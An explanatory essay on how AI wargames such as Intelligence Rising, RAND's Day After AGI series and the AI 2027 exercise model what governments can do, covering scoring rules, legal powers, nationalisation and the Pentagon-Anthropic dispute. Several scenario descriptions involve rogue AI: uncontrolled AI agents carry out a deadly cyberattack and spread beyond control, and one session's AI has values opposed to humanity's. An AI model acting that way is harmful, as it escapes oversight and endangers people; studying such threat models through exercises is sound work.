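# How AI wargames and tabletop exercises represent government capacity

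## What these exercises are and what government capacity means in them

A wargame is an exercise in which people play the decision-makers in an imagined conflict or crisis, choose what to do, and face the consequences within the game. The military form dates to late eighteenth-century Prussia, where officers used it to learn strategy safely. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes its later uses in diplomacy, nuclear strategy, business and medicine. Since 2017, researchers have also built exercises about the future of artificial intelligence. Players become presidents, defence ministers and heads of AI companies, and a few hours of play represent anything from a week of crisis to more than a decade. Many of the scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though experts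 still dispute the definition.

A player acting as president can use only the capabilities that the designers wrote down or that the person running the session accepts, while a real president inherits a civil service, a body of law and several intelligence agencies. Serving officials, congressional staffers and researchers from the leading AI companies have all taken part in such exercises. Some of them may one day face the real decisions, and an exercise could leave them with a false picture of what a state can do.

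### Running a game and settling what happens

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts games by size. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players read a prompt, choose a response and explain it, usually with no consequences. A full-scale wargame runs for days and can take a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall in between, with a few hours of discussion and decisions around a table, and include the best-known AI exercises. "Exercise" on its own covers all three types.

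A facilitator runs the session, briefs the players, keeps time and often speaks for the rest of the world. The facilitator may also adjudicate, which means deciding whether a player's action succeeds and what follows from it. For example, if the player acting as US president bans the export of AI chips to China, adjudication determines whether smugglers get the chips through anyway. It can rest on one person's judgment, written rules, dice, or a script that the organisers finished before the players arrived. Some games have a white cell, one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate, so that players do not suspect the facilitator of steering the game.

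Free-form games rely almost entirely on the facilitator's judgment. Avin and his co-authors ran games like this for the first two years of their project. Players chose their own roles and could try anything, with the advice that about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10% chance of happening. Each turn represented a year or two. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with help from a random number generator, so results depended heavily on what Avin and his co-authors call the facilitator's "world model", meaning that person's picture of how states, companies and technologies behave. They tried to keep this picture accurate by following the research closely and by asking players, at the end, to record any disagreement with how an action had turned out. This safeguard probably helps less with government capacity, because players who have never seen a ministry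 work cannot tell when the facilitator makes one unrealistically effective.

In rule-based games, the designer makes some of those judgments in advance. In the semi-structured game that Avin and colleagues built next, each organisation had a limited stock of AI "talent" and rolled one die for each unit it put into a project. A chart of technologies showed which early advances unlocked which later ones. Because every group plays under the same rules, researchers can look for patterns across sessions, which Avin and colleagues found difficult with free-form games. However, a designer's mistake about governments recurs in every session, while a facilitator's mistake may vary between sessions.

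Scripted discussion leaves little to adjudicate because the organisers write the course of events beforehand. An expert briefs the players on the latest bad news, the players debate what to recommend, and the script continues regardless of their recommendations. Most exercises mix these methods, and rule-based games in particular tend to fall back on the facilitator when a player tries something the rules do not cover.

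### The main exercises

Intelligence Rising has the longest published record. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), got the idea in 2017 from a three-person role-play at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, "did not end well". Development started in earnest in 2018, and a five-day workshop in 2019 turned the free-form game into a structured one. Four teams play, two as states (typically the United States and China) and two as technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to its moves without knowing the others', and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. A team can take up to two policy actions per turn, which are open-ended and described in its own words. It also divides research effort among technologies and has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power.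 A session lasts about four hours and often covers ten to fourteen years in two-year rounds.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their published lessons from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. The lessons are the recollections of three senior facilitators, collected through a structured interview process, so they are good evidence of what experienced facilitators found striking but weaker evidence of how often any particular thing happened.

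RAND, an American research organisation, runs the Day After AGI series of exercises. Each takes two hours, needs no preparation, and involves ten to 16 people. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator chairs the committee as National Security Advisor. In the first of two turns, players learn of a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. The world is as it is today unless the scenario states otherwise.

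Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later it emerges that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts its total in the hundreds. The series continues with *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report on biological threats.

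The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own development and surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. The group's exercise lasts four hours, takes eight to 14 people, and begins in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. The group explains on its *About Us* page that it starts there because major government intervention is unlikely before then. Government players therefore enter late, after a theft they could not prevent.

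The roles in the AI 2027 team's wargame include the US president, China and the head of a leading AI company, according to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, an appeal for volunteers to build a version for the general public. The AI researcher Steven Adler wrote up a session with a dozen players, whose roles included a president and a chief of staff. Each half-hour round represented a few months. Adler played the AI, and his dice roll at the start determined that its values would not match humanity's.

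There are many smaller efforts. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an AI crisis simulation in Washington in April 2025, described in its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), and RAND has run a set of sessions in Europe. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 people to Ottawa, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. This event is a borderline case because, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), breakout groups discussed several possible futures for 2030, and nobody seems to have acted as the government. In such a workshop, a group can recommend "kill switches" for a superintelligent AI without anyone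 having to work out how to implement them.

### Teaching and finding out

Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching exercise, though they think its open range of actions also makes it useful for exploring what might happen. CSER describes the aims as making radically transformative AI feel plausible to government and company teams, passing on lessons from AI governance research, and studying how these audiences reason. RAND's exercises are meant to produce findings. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts identify the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the response plans ("playbooks") they found missing. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The AI Futures Project does some of both. Its staff say that the exercise helps participants think, and more than a dozen sessions informed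 the *AI 2027* scenario.

The consequences of an error about government capacity depend on the exercise's purpose. In a teaching game about companies racing one another, letting a president close a company simply by ordering it may be a harmless shortcut, unless players leave believing that real presidents can do this. In an exercise meant to produce findings, the same shortcut distorts the results. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year and an American company then claims to have got there first. Players wanted the US government to be able to understand such technical claims, and the most aggressive responses that some favoured would have required cutting short its normal procedures. These findings are informative only because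 the exercise did not give players those abilities automatically.

There is some evidence that role-play predicts behaviour. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong in which people who acted out a conflict with one another forecast the real decisions much more accurately than people who tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. But this is evidence about what decision-makers choose, not about whether anyone obeys their orders, and the people who would have to obey seldom take part in the exercises.

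### What it takes to halt a training run

A government may order a company to halt a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which thousands of chips produce a new AI model. For the order to work, officials must first learn of the run, through a reporting rule, an informant or an intelligence agency, and understand why this one is worrying. They need the authority to stop it, under a statute or emergency power that a court will not quickly suspend, and they must decide before the run ends. The company must then comply, or officials must be able to enter the data centre and enforce the order. Finally, they must confirm that the company has not moved the work to another site or restarted it under another name.

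Government capacity is what a state could do if it chose to. It includes the state's resources, authority, information and speed, and its ability to carry out orders. The example involves all of these, and every step needs money and skilled staff. It also shows why capacity is easy to overrate. If each of the five steps independently had an 80% chance of success, the order would succeed only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A facilitator who considers only whether the company would defy the president, and puts the chance of obedience at 80%, would make the state more than twice as effective as those odds imply.

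The main exercises would each compress the sequence at a different point. In Intelligence Rising, the order would be one of the American team's two policy actions for the turn, and a single ruling would cover all five steps. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a player might give the order in one sentence during a round that represents several months. RAND's players would recommend the halt to a president who is not in the room, and they would discuss confirming compliance only if someone raised it.

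An exercise overstates a government's capacity when it lets an action succeed more often, more quickly or with fewer resources than it would for the real state in the same situation. It understates capacity when the action succeeds less often, more slowly or with more resources. Suppose the real United States would succeed in stopping a given training run four times in ten and would need two months to do it. A facilitator who lets the order succeed eight times in ten overstates how often it works. If the facilitator also makes every halt take a year, the exercise understates the government's speed. These errors do not cancel out, because the run may be over before the halt takes effect. An exercise can likewise overstate the government's ability to notice the run while understating its authority to stop it, so it helps to assess each step separately before giving an overall verdict.

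The standard of comparison is uncertain because nobody can observe how often an order would succeed if no government has ever given it. So the comparison has to rest on related facts, such as what the statutes allow, how many qualified inspectors a state employs, and how long similar orders took in other industries.

### Will and danger

Will is whether a government wants to act, as distinct from whether it could. If either is missing, the training run continues, so the result looks the same from outside. The AI Futures Project reports that in some of its sessions the governments are "asleep at the wheel" and cede power to the leading company. Because those governments did not try to act, their inaction is no evidence that they would have failed.

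RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* summarises sessions in which players faced a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks and a troublesome model whose developer the state had publicly backed and funded. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic damage of turning on a strategic asset. If a group left the developer alone for those reasons, an observer could easily record that the state was unable to control it, even though RAND describes the government as still having leverage at this stage. The obstacle was the damage that using this leverage would cause, which neither new legal powers nor another hundred inspectors would have reduced.

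In the second turn, the organisers added a competitor with equal capabilities, few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run its model. The government had the same ministers, laws and budget as before, but it lost its leverage because no order to a company can recall a file already on thousands of other people's computers. An exercise designer can make any government look helpless or competent by changing how hard the problem is, so the comparison in the definitions has to hold the situation fixed.

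Players don't always separate the limits of government capacity from the severity of the scenario. Smith and colleagues found that participants in all four runs of Robot Insurgency questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of robots, vehicles and other software-controlled machines, and called its existing ability poor. Many also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible, given how far the scenario had let it spread. The first judgment is about the United States and would still apply in a much milder scenario. The second depends on how far the AI had spread, which the designers chose; they deliberately leaned towards loss of control because they thought that risk worth studying. A reader told only that players felt overwhelmed cannot tell how much of this was due to weak government capacity and how much to the scenario.

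A government that is willing to build capacity can do so if it has enough time. In a crisis that lasts a week, it has only the laws and staff it started with. Participants in Robot Insurgency complained that the United States had neither thought through a response plan nor built the means to carry one out. This is a lack of capacity during the crisis, but it came at least partly from a lack of will in the years before, when there was time to prepare. Intelligence Rising can cover those years. A team that wants to be able to halt training runs in the 2030s can pass the law and hire the inspectors in the 2020s, if it is willing to use one of its two policy actions on something that will not help it for several turns.

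## Money, talent and strength: the resources government players receive

The American team in Intelligence Rising starts with a budget, scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and a stock of AI "talent". The two companies start with the same five kinds of resource, so on paper a president and a chief executive differ only in how much of each they hold. This makes the game easy to teach, but anything special about being a government has to be represented by a larger number or added by the facilitator.

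### What the scores buy

Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a short set of slides for new players, lists the uses of each score. Teams use hard power for military action. Soft power shapes narratives, attracts talent, influences world events and helps a team develop legislation. Teams use cyber power to hack others and defend themselves. They can use their budget to strengthen the other scores, hire talent or "buy your position on the world stage".

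To use one of its two policy actions, a team describes what it wants to do and which scores it will commit. The facilitator then rolls several six-sided dice, and each five or six counts as a success. In one session, the Chinese team committed three points of hard power and seven of cyber power to an attack on Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had openly started the last stage of work on AGI. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, and the company's attempt at AGI failed.

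The scores also help decide who wins. A team wins by safely developing a transformative technology, or by holding one score three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if an unsafe version appears first, or if a shared measure of global stability, which starts at seven out of ten, reaches zero. A company can therefore beat the United States by staying three points richer for a full turn, which a real government would not consider a defeat. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that state teams often build up soft, hard or cyber power because it is a way to win. Some of the arms-racing in these games may therefore come from the scoring rules rather than from how states behave.

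### Talent, dice and the technology tree

Every turn, each team, including the governments, must assign all its talent to research chosen from the technology tree. In the online version, the tree has two lanes. One covers language and modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams unlock the levels of each lane in order. At the fourth level, they can try for AGI or for "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of specialised systems that together could do what an AGI does.

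Research gives teams more of the resources they started with. On the sample cards, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a product that completes users' text adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power.

In an illustrative case, the American government has three units of talent, Alphabet has eight, and each puts all its talent into one technology. Avin and colleagues gave each project one die per unit of talent. If a research die succeeds on a five or six, as in policy actions, it has a one-in-three chance of success, and the chance of at least one success with n dice is 1 − (2/3)^n. The published rules don't specify how many successes a project needs, so the table shows three possibilities.

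| Units of talent | One success needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (government) | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 8 (Alphabet) | 96% | 80% | 53% |
| 9 | 97% | 86% | 62% |

If a project needs only one success, a government with three-eighths of Alphabet's talent looks like a serious rival. It succeeds 70% of the time, and its next unit of talent adds ten percentage points to its chance, while Alphabet's adds one. If the project needs three successes, the government has little chance. Real projects are probably closer to the three-success case, because training a frontier model takes some minimum number of chips, and falling well below that minimum does more than slightly reduce a laboratory's chance of training the same model. With the same scores, a facilitator who requires one success rather than three therefore overstates what a small state laboratory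 can do.

Alphabet can also split its effort across projects. If it puts four dice on each of two projects, it has an 80% chance of succeeding at each under the one-success rule, while the government must choose one project or accept low odds on several. This part seems realistic.

A president who moves national researchers between projects every turn is less realistic. Government scientists work in separate agencies with their own missions and funding from the legislature, and the most capable AI researchers mostly work outside government.

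### One number for many abilities

A talent unit in Intelligence Rising covers researchers, data and computing power together. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of how teams try to gain more units: the United States offers more visas to AI researchers, China invests in semiconductor manufacturing, and Tencent, the Chinese company in the game, funds scholarships. In the real world, these measures would have different effects at different speeds. A visa rule could bring researchers within a year, but they would still need chips, and a chip factory takes several years to build. In the game, all three measures give a team extra dice. One participant objected, and the designers added a separate mechanism for computing power.

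Cyber power has a similar problem, since one number covers both attack and defence. The United States has some of the world's best offensive hackers and a long record of breaches at its own agencies, so a high score makes its networks too safe and a low score makes its intelligence services too weak. In the session in which China attacked Alphabet, the facilitator later remarked that Alphabet had more cyber capability than the American government and so could plausibly have hidden its AGI work. A technology company may well defend its own servers better than a government department does without being able to outmatch the National Security Agency, but a single score can't represent that difference.

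Soft power is the broadest score. It combines a country's reputation abroad, its appeal to foreign scientists and its leader's ability to pass laws at home. These can move in opposite directions. A president might be popular with allies but face a hostile Congress, and hosting a successful summit should not make it easier for a team to pass a domestic licensing law. Facilitators often correct for this by adding their own checks, for instance on attempts at nationalisation.

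The scoring system leaves out legal authority, which is the main thing a government has and a company lacks. A ministry can refuse a licence, while a company can only lobby against the refusal, but the system counts both actions as spending soft power.

A chief executive can spend a company's cash more or less at once, subject to the board, but a state's money is allocated for particular purposes, and officials who spend it on something else may be breaking the law. Treating the two as the same kind of budget gives the government player more freedom than real presidents have. But a small starting budget also leaves out a state's ability to tax and borrow on a scale no company can match.

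The scores also have no units. A budget of five does not represent any sum of money, so nobody can check whether it is right for the United States in 2026. This may not matter to teachers, who mainly need players to feel the pressure of scarcity, but it means a session cannot show whether a government could afford something.

### Exercises without a common scoreboard

RAND's Day After AGI exercises, as Smith and colleagues describe them, don't use budgets or power scores. Players assume the government has whatever resources they believe the real United States has, and shortages come up in discussion. In Robot Insurgency, participants said the government would need to analyse dangerous AI models at short notice. Many pointed out that the people able to do this are mostly in the private sector, and they were unsure whether the government should build an in-house team or form a standing partnership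 with AI companies. This discussion is more informative than a low talent score because participants identified the missing skill and who has it.

The drawback of RAND's format is that players' resources never run out. A committee can recommend hardening the power grid, building a model-analysis team and preparing a national shutdown plan in the same two hours, without having to choose among them. The format is therefore likely to show fairly accurately which abilities the government lacks today, but to overstate how many it could acquire at once.

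Contrary Research, the research arm of an American venture capital firm, built a simulation for one of its retreats that sits between the two. Five teams play six rounds covering mid-2026 to mid-2028, and an AI game master decides the results without dice. Every team has four private scores from 0 to 100, but what they measure varies by team. The US government's starting scores include 70 for global influence and 50 for its confidence that deployed AI is safe. Contrary Research's *People's Republic of China*, the briefing for the Chinese team, gives the country 35 for how near it is to matching American computing power. Contrary Research's *OpenBrain* gives the leading company 80 for its lead in capabilities.

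The company's and the government's numbers are unrelated, so they can't show that the company is ten points stronger. A written list of assets describes what governments can do, and this works better than the numbers. The American team has regulatory authority over domestic laboratories, with the caveat that "enforcement is hard". The entry on chip export controls is less careful. It lets the team tighten or loosen them "at will", which ignores the influence of smugglers and allied governments.

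In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the main resource is computing power. AIs do most of the important work in its scenario, and the number of AIs an actor can run depends on its chips, so its share of the world's computing power partly stands in for money and talent. In one session, the leading American company's AIs made up about a fifth of all AIs at the start and more than half at one later point. Unlike a budget of five, this share corresponds to a real quantity, so someone who disagrees with it can cite chip sales as evidence.

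But a share of computing power measures who owns the chips, and in the United States companies own most of them. How much of that computing power counts as the president's depends on what the president can make companies do. The measure also mixes existing chips with future production. When missiles destroyed data centres during the same session, a month of Taiwan's production became a larger fraction of what was left, so Taiwan mattered more even though it was making no more chips.

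### Do companies outgrow the state?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that American AI companies grow so large in their games that their research capacity and ready cash match or exceed the government's. According to a footnote, the cash comparison covers only what a government could put into AI research, not its whole treasury. Because the companies have more research capacity, the American team asks them to build autonomous weapons, and it often has to offer something in return, such as favourable regulation. Before states can race each other directly, they often have to take over a company.

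Some of this growth comes from the rules. Successful research gives a team more talent and budget, so a team that starts with more dice also gains more. In the example above, Alphabet can expect 2.7 successes a turn and the government one, and the gap widens from there. The designers intended this. In 2019 they had seen talented researchers join DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, because other talented researchers were already there, and they wanted the game to show how an early lead grows. Under these rules, one would expect games to end with dominant companies, so that outcome isn't independent evidence that real companies will outgrow real states.

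Actual budgets are a better test, and Britain is a good case because it publishes its plans. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) planned £66 million for its AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the next four years. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. In the same report, DSIT calls it the leading government capability of its kind in the world. The institute says it also funds outside work, with more than £15 million in grants.

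The UK government also funds AI outside the institute. It set up a Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025 with up to £500 million and launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. Even if none of these sums overlap, the institute, the unit and the research funding total about £2.3 billion, or less than £600 million a year over four years.

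Contrary's fictional OpenBrain spends $40 billion (roughly £30 billion) a year on computing power alone, about fifty times what the British state spends on AI. That figure is a designer's assumption about one company, but even if it were ten times too high, the company would still outspend the British state on AI by about five to one. Judged by money already committed to AI, the facilitators' observation looks right for Britain. If anything, the game overstates governments' resources by putting them on the same scale as the companies.

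Committed money is a poor measure of capacity, though. The £60 million reflects a decision that a government could change if it became frightened enough. The US federal government spends trillions of dollars a year, and in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario a leading American company that has just claimed to have built AGI asks it for direct support. A designer who bases a state's budget on its current AI spending is therefore mostly measuring its willingness to spend, and understates what it could afford within a few years. That budget is about right for a crisis lasting a week, since few legislatures can release large sums in days.

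People are harder to get than money. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce set up in 2023, and it took more than two years to reach 100 technical staff, even with strong political backing and a friendly press. Intelligence Rising's two-year rounds leave time for that much hiring, but not for a government to build a rival to a frontier laboratory, whatever its budget, unless it took over an existing one. The game most clearly overstates government capacity by letting a team convert budget into talent with a single action. It may also make takeovers too easy. In one of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples, China nationalises the technology company Baidu and its cyber score rises enough to give it a decisive advantage. Real engineers might resign, emigrate or work less hard for their new employer.

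### Which governments get a seat

Intelligence Rising usually has players only for the United States and China, and states without players have no scores. The first structured version gave each government two characters, a president and a defence minister, which left out finance ministries, regulators and legislatures. Twenty-eight of the 43 games were held in Britain, Belgium, Sweden, France or Singapore, so most took place in countries whose own governments had no players.

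Over some 30 early games, Avin and colleagues tried out roles including health ministries, diplomatic services, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations. In one session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later explained that most of these roles disappeared because actors with no advanced AI research of their own, and no remit to govern it directly, had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much.

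The rule that a team without AI talent has no dice to roll doesn't explain this, because the early games were free-form and the facilitator judged the outcome of every action. If the facilitator believed that a European regulation would not slow an American company, it didn't, and the EU player had no effect. The result then reflects the beliefs of three or four researchers who knew AI well but may have known less about EU institutions, which is still some evidence. That players in these roles found few moves to make is partly separate evidence, because they could attempt anything. But someone who has never worked in the European Commission may run out of ideas long before a real commissioner would.

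The evidence is also old. The free-form period ended in 2019, before the EU had proposed its AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The EU now has a remit to govern advanced AI, so it meets the designers' own test for inclusion. Britain had no AI institute in 2019, but its officials now test leading models before release under agreements with the main developers. These changes don't prove that Britain or the EU would affect how a race between the United States and China ends, but an exercise that leaves them out can't show that they wouldn't.

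Taiwan is the strangest omission. In around a third of the more recent games, computing power was the leading reason for Chinese action against the island, and the Chinese military seized the factories of TSMC, the company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. This set American teams back badly. With no Taiwan player, nobody could disable the factories before the invaders arrived, ration chips between customers or bargain with Washington over protection. The Netherlands, home of the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, is in a similar position. States like these have little frontier AI of their own but a good deal of control over whether others can develop it.

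Actors without players still exist in the game, as part of the world the facilitator runs. In one session all the players, representing the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, agreed to stop most research into new capabilities. Only afterwards did they realise that companies nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, would carry on. A European or Japanese government might have helped to bind those companies, but nobody was playing one.

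Contrary's simulation puts the EU, Britain and a group of allied countries into one team. Its briefing gives the team regulatory authority, no frontier laboratories and limited computing power, and its goal is to stop any single actor from dominating. This is better than leaving them out, although it makes about thirty governments act as one, which they don't do in reality. The designers of Intelligence Rising could test at little expense whether its empty seats reflect Europe's real influence or the facilitators' assumptions. They could record a European player's actions in one session and have several facilitators adjudicate them separately, at least one of whom has worked in an EU institution. If the facilitators all judged that the actions changed little, that would be evidence that the empty seats reflect Europe's real influence.

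## Legal authority and force: what government players may order

Intelligence Rising has no score for legal authority, so the American team learns what it may order by attempting an action and hearing the facilitator's ruling. Contrary Research's players can look up what they may order, because their briefings list it.

### Permitted powers and open play

Designers who give players a list of permitted powers settle legal questions in advance. Players can use any listed power without debating whether a court would object, but they must drop any other idea or persuade the game master to make an exception. In an open action space, players may propose anything, and the facilitator attaches a hurdle or consequence to each proposal, such as a difficult dice roll, a fall in the shared measure of global stability, or a hostile reaction from another country.

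Open play can make governments look very powerful. In the free-form games that Avin and colleagues ran, participants tried taxing technology companies or breaking them up without having to identify a statute that allowed it. The US government has tried something similar with Alphabet. The Justice Department sued its subsidiary Google over its search business in October 2020. A judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024, and in September 2025 declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. After about five years, or two and a half rounds of Intelligence Rising, the company has not been broken up.

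Players leave much of a government's authority unused. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation and tended to react to AI products already on the market. A real president, by contrast, has lawyers who can search for forgotten statutes. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" that reflects research on governing frontier AI, but the 43 games they analysed don't include any that used it. A menu like this should help players who don't know what a ministry can do, but it will tend to contain only powers that researchers have already written about.

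RAND's format falls between the two. The staffs' prepared options work like a list, but players can ask whether an option is feasible and recommend something else. Nobody rules on whether an order would work, so any doubts about authority have to come from the players.

### Taking over a company

Nationalisation, in which a state takes ownership of a company, is probably the boldest domestic order in these games. In a large minority of Intelligence Rising sessions, the American and Chinese states race each other directly, and the race often starts with a takeover.

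When the American team attempts a takeover, the facilitator adds extra checks. These include an internal stability check, which represents opposition in Congress, and a soft power check of the government's score against the company's, which represents a legal challenge. Facilitators varied somewhat in how they resolved these attempts. Chinese teams' attempts at complete nationalisation usually succeed.

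Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't specify the dice for the opposed check, but the game's usual rule, which counts fives and sixes as successes, gives a rough idea of its effect. Suppose each side rolls one die per point of soft power and the government needs more successes than the company. With four points each, the government wins 35% of the time. If the company has grown to six points, the government wins only 22% of the time, and it still has to get past Congress.

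Soft power is a strange measure of a company's chances in court, since judges are supposed to rule on the law regardless of the company's popularity. If low stability makes the stability check harder, which seems the natural reading, a frightened country is less likely to accept a takeover. But Congress has sometimes expanded government power when the country was frightened. For example, it passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened the government's surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

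These checks steer American teams towards public-private partnerships. In one example the United States takes a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division, and in others the government and a company create a joint organisation to build advanced AI. The state provides military protection, but the company often keeps the final decision on whether to deploy the most powerful systems. American companies also deceive their government much more often than Chinese companies deceive theirs.

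Players on the Chinese teams skip most of this bargaining. The government and company teams spend most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitator introduces them as separate teams. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is realistic because Chinese firms usually support the state when asked, and they cite one 2020 source for the claim that such firms represent the state's interests. The players' behavior is weak evidence of how China works, because they were mostly Europeans and North Americans acting on their own picture of the country.

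Intelligence Rising is probably right that the Chinese state would eventually win a conflict with a Chinese company, but it probably overstates how reliably companies obey before then. In June 2021 the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York although, according to press reports, regulators had urged it to wait. Within days, the regulators ordered app stores in China to remove its app, and a year later they fined it about $1.2 billion. If a company secretly trained a dangerous model, such a punishment might come too late. A facilitator could allow for disobedience by asking the company's players, in secret, whether they comply, as the game already does with parties to international AI treaties.

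### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is the main American law for directing industry in an emergency. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could replenish its forces quickly. Schadlow, in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, counts hundreds of uses since then, some of them only loosely related to defence. The government can use it to put its own orders ahead of a company's other orders, allocate scarce materials, finance production and demand information from industry.

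American teams in Intelligence Rising very rarely invoke the Act, even when they form partnerships with AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is because, by the later stages, companies have enough soft power and economic power to avoid such drastic action. This explanation is plausible, but the rules are also partly responsible. Companies gain soft power as they succeed, and a facilitator may use soft power to decide whether a government can force a company to do something. Some players may not know the Act exists, and others may prefer a partnership because it's quicker to negotiate than a takeover.

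Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the Act as effectively letting federal agencies nationalise companies or take control of their operations. This seems too strong. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests more cautiously that the government may be able to use the Act to bring AGI development into a single project under its control. No court has ruled on that reading. A facilitator who let a president take over Alphabet by citing the Act would be assuming that the government would win a case that lawyers would contest for months.

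So far, governments have used the Act on AI companies in smaller ways. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on it to make developers report training runs above a certain size and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon went further, threatening to use the Act to make the AI company Anthropic remove safeguards from its model, according to a public statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because the label implied that the model was dangerous and using the Act implied that it was essential. The Pentagon eventually chose the label over the Act.

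The games are therefore probably right to treat an American takeover under the Act as rare, but they leave out its smaller uses. A reporting duty would give the American team information about companies' secret research, and the team can threaten to use the Act during negotiations without using up a policy action. Cecire (2025) argues that when Congress renews the Act, it could clarify whether the Act is for emergencies or for routine policy. A designer including the Act has to decide this too, because it determines whether players can use the Act before a crisis starts.

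### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best available test of what an American president can order an AI company to do. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the surveillance of American citizens, and in early 2026 it refused to lift these restrictions. The government rejected any limits on how it used the model.

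On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, posted that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley, points out the tension between these statements. Wiley also observed at the time that the government had not yet issued a formal exclusion order.

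A supply-chain risk normally means somebody might tamper with something the government buys, for example by hiding a back door in a router. Hegseth formalised his designation on 3 March under two procurement laws: section 3252 of the defence title of federal law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which concerns sabotage by "any person". Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, notes that the government had rarely used the Act and could have wound down the contract through ordinary procurement channels. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington.

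In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in late March while the case continued. In the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, she found that the government had probably punished the company for disagreeing with it. The government had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and had skipped safeguards that Congress requires, including considering less intrusive measures.

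In Washington, the federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military AI purchases during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges doubted at the 19 May hearing that they could second-guess Hegseth. They also suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the company might justify the label.

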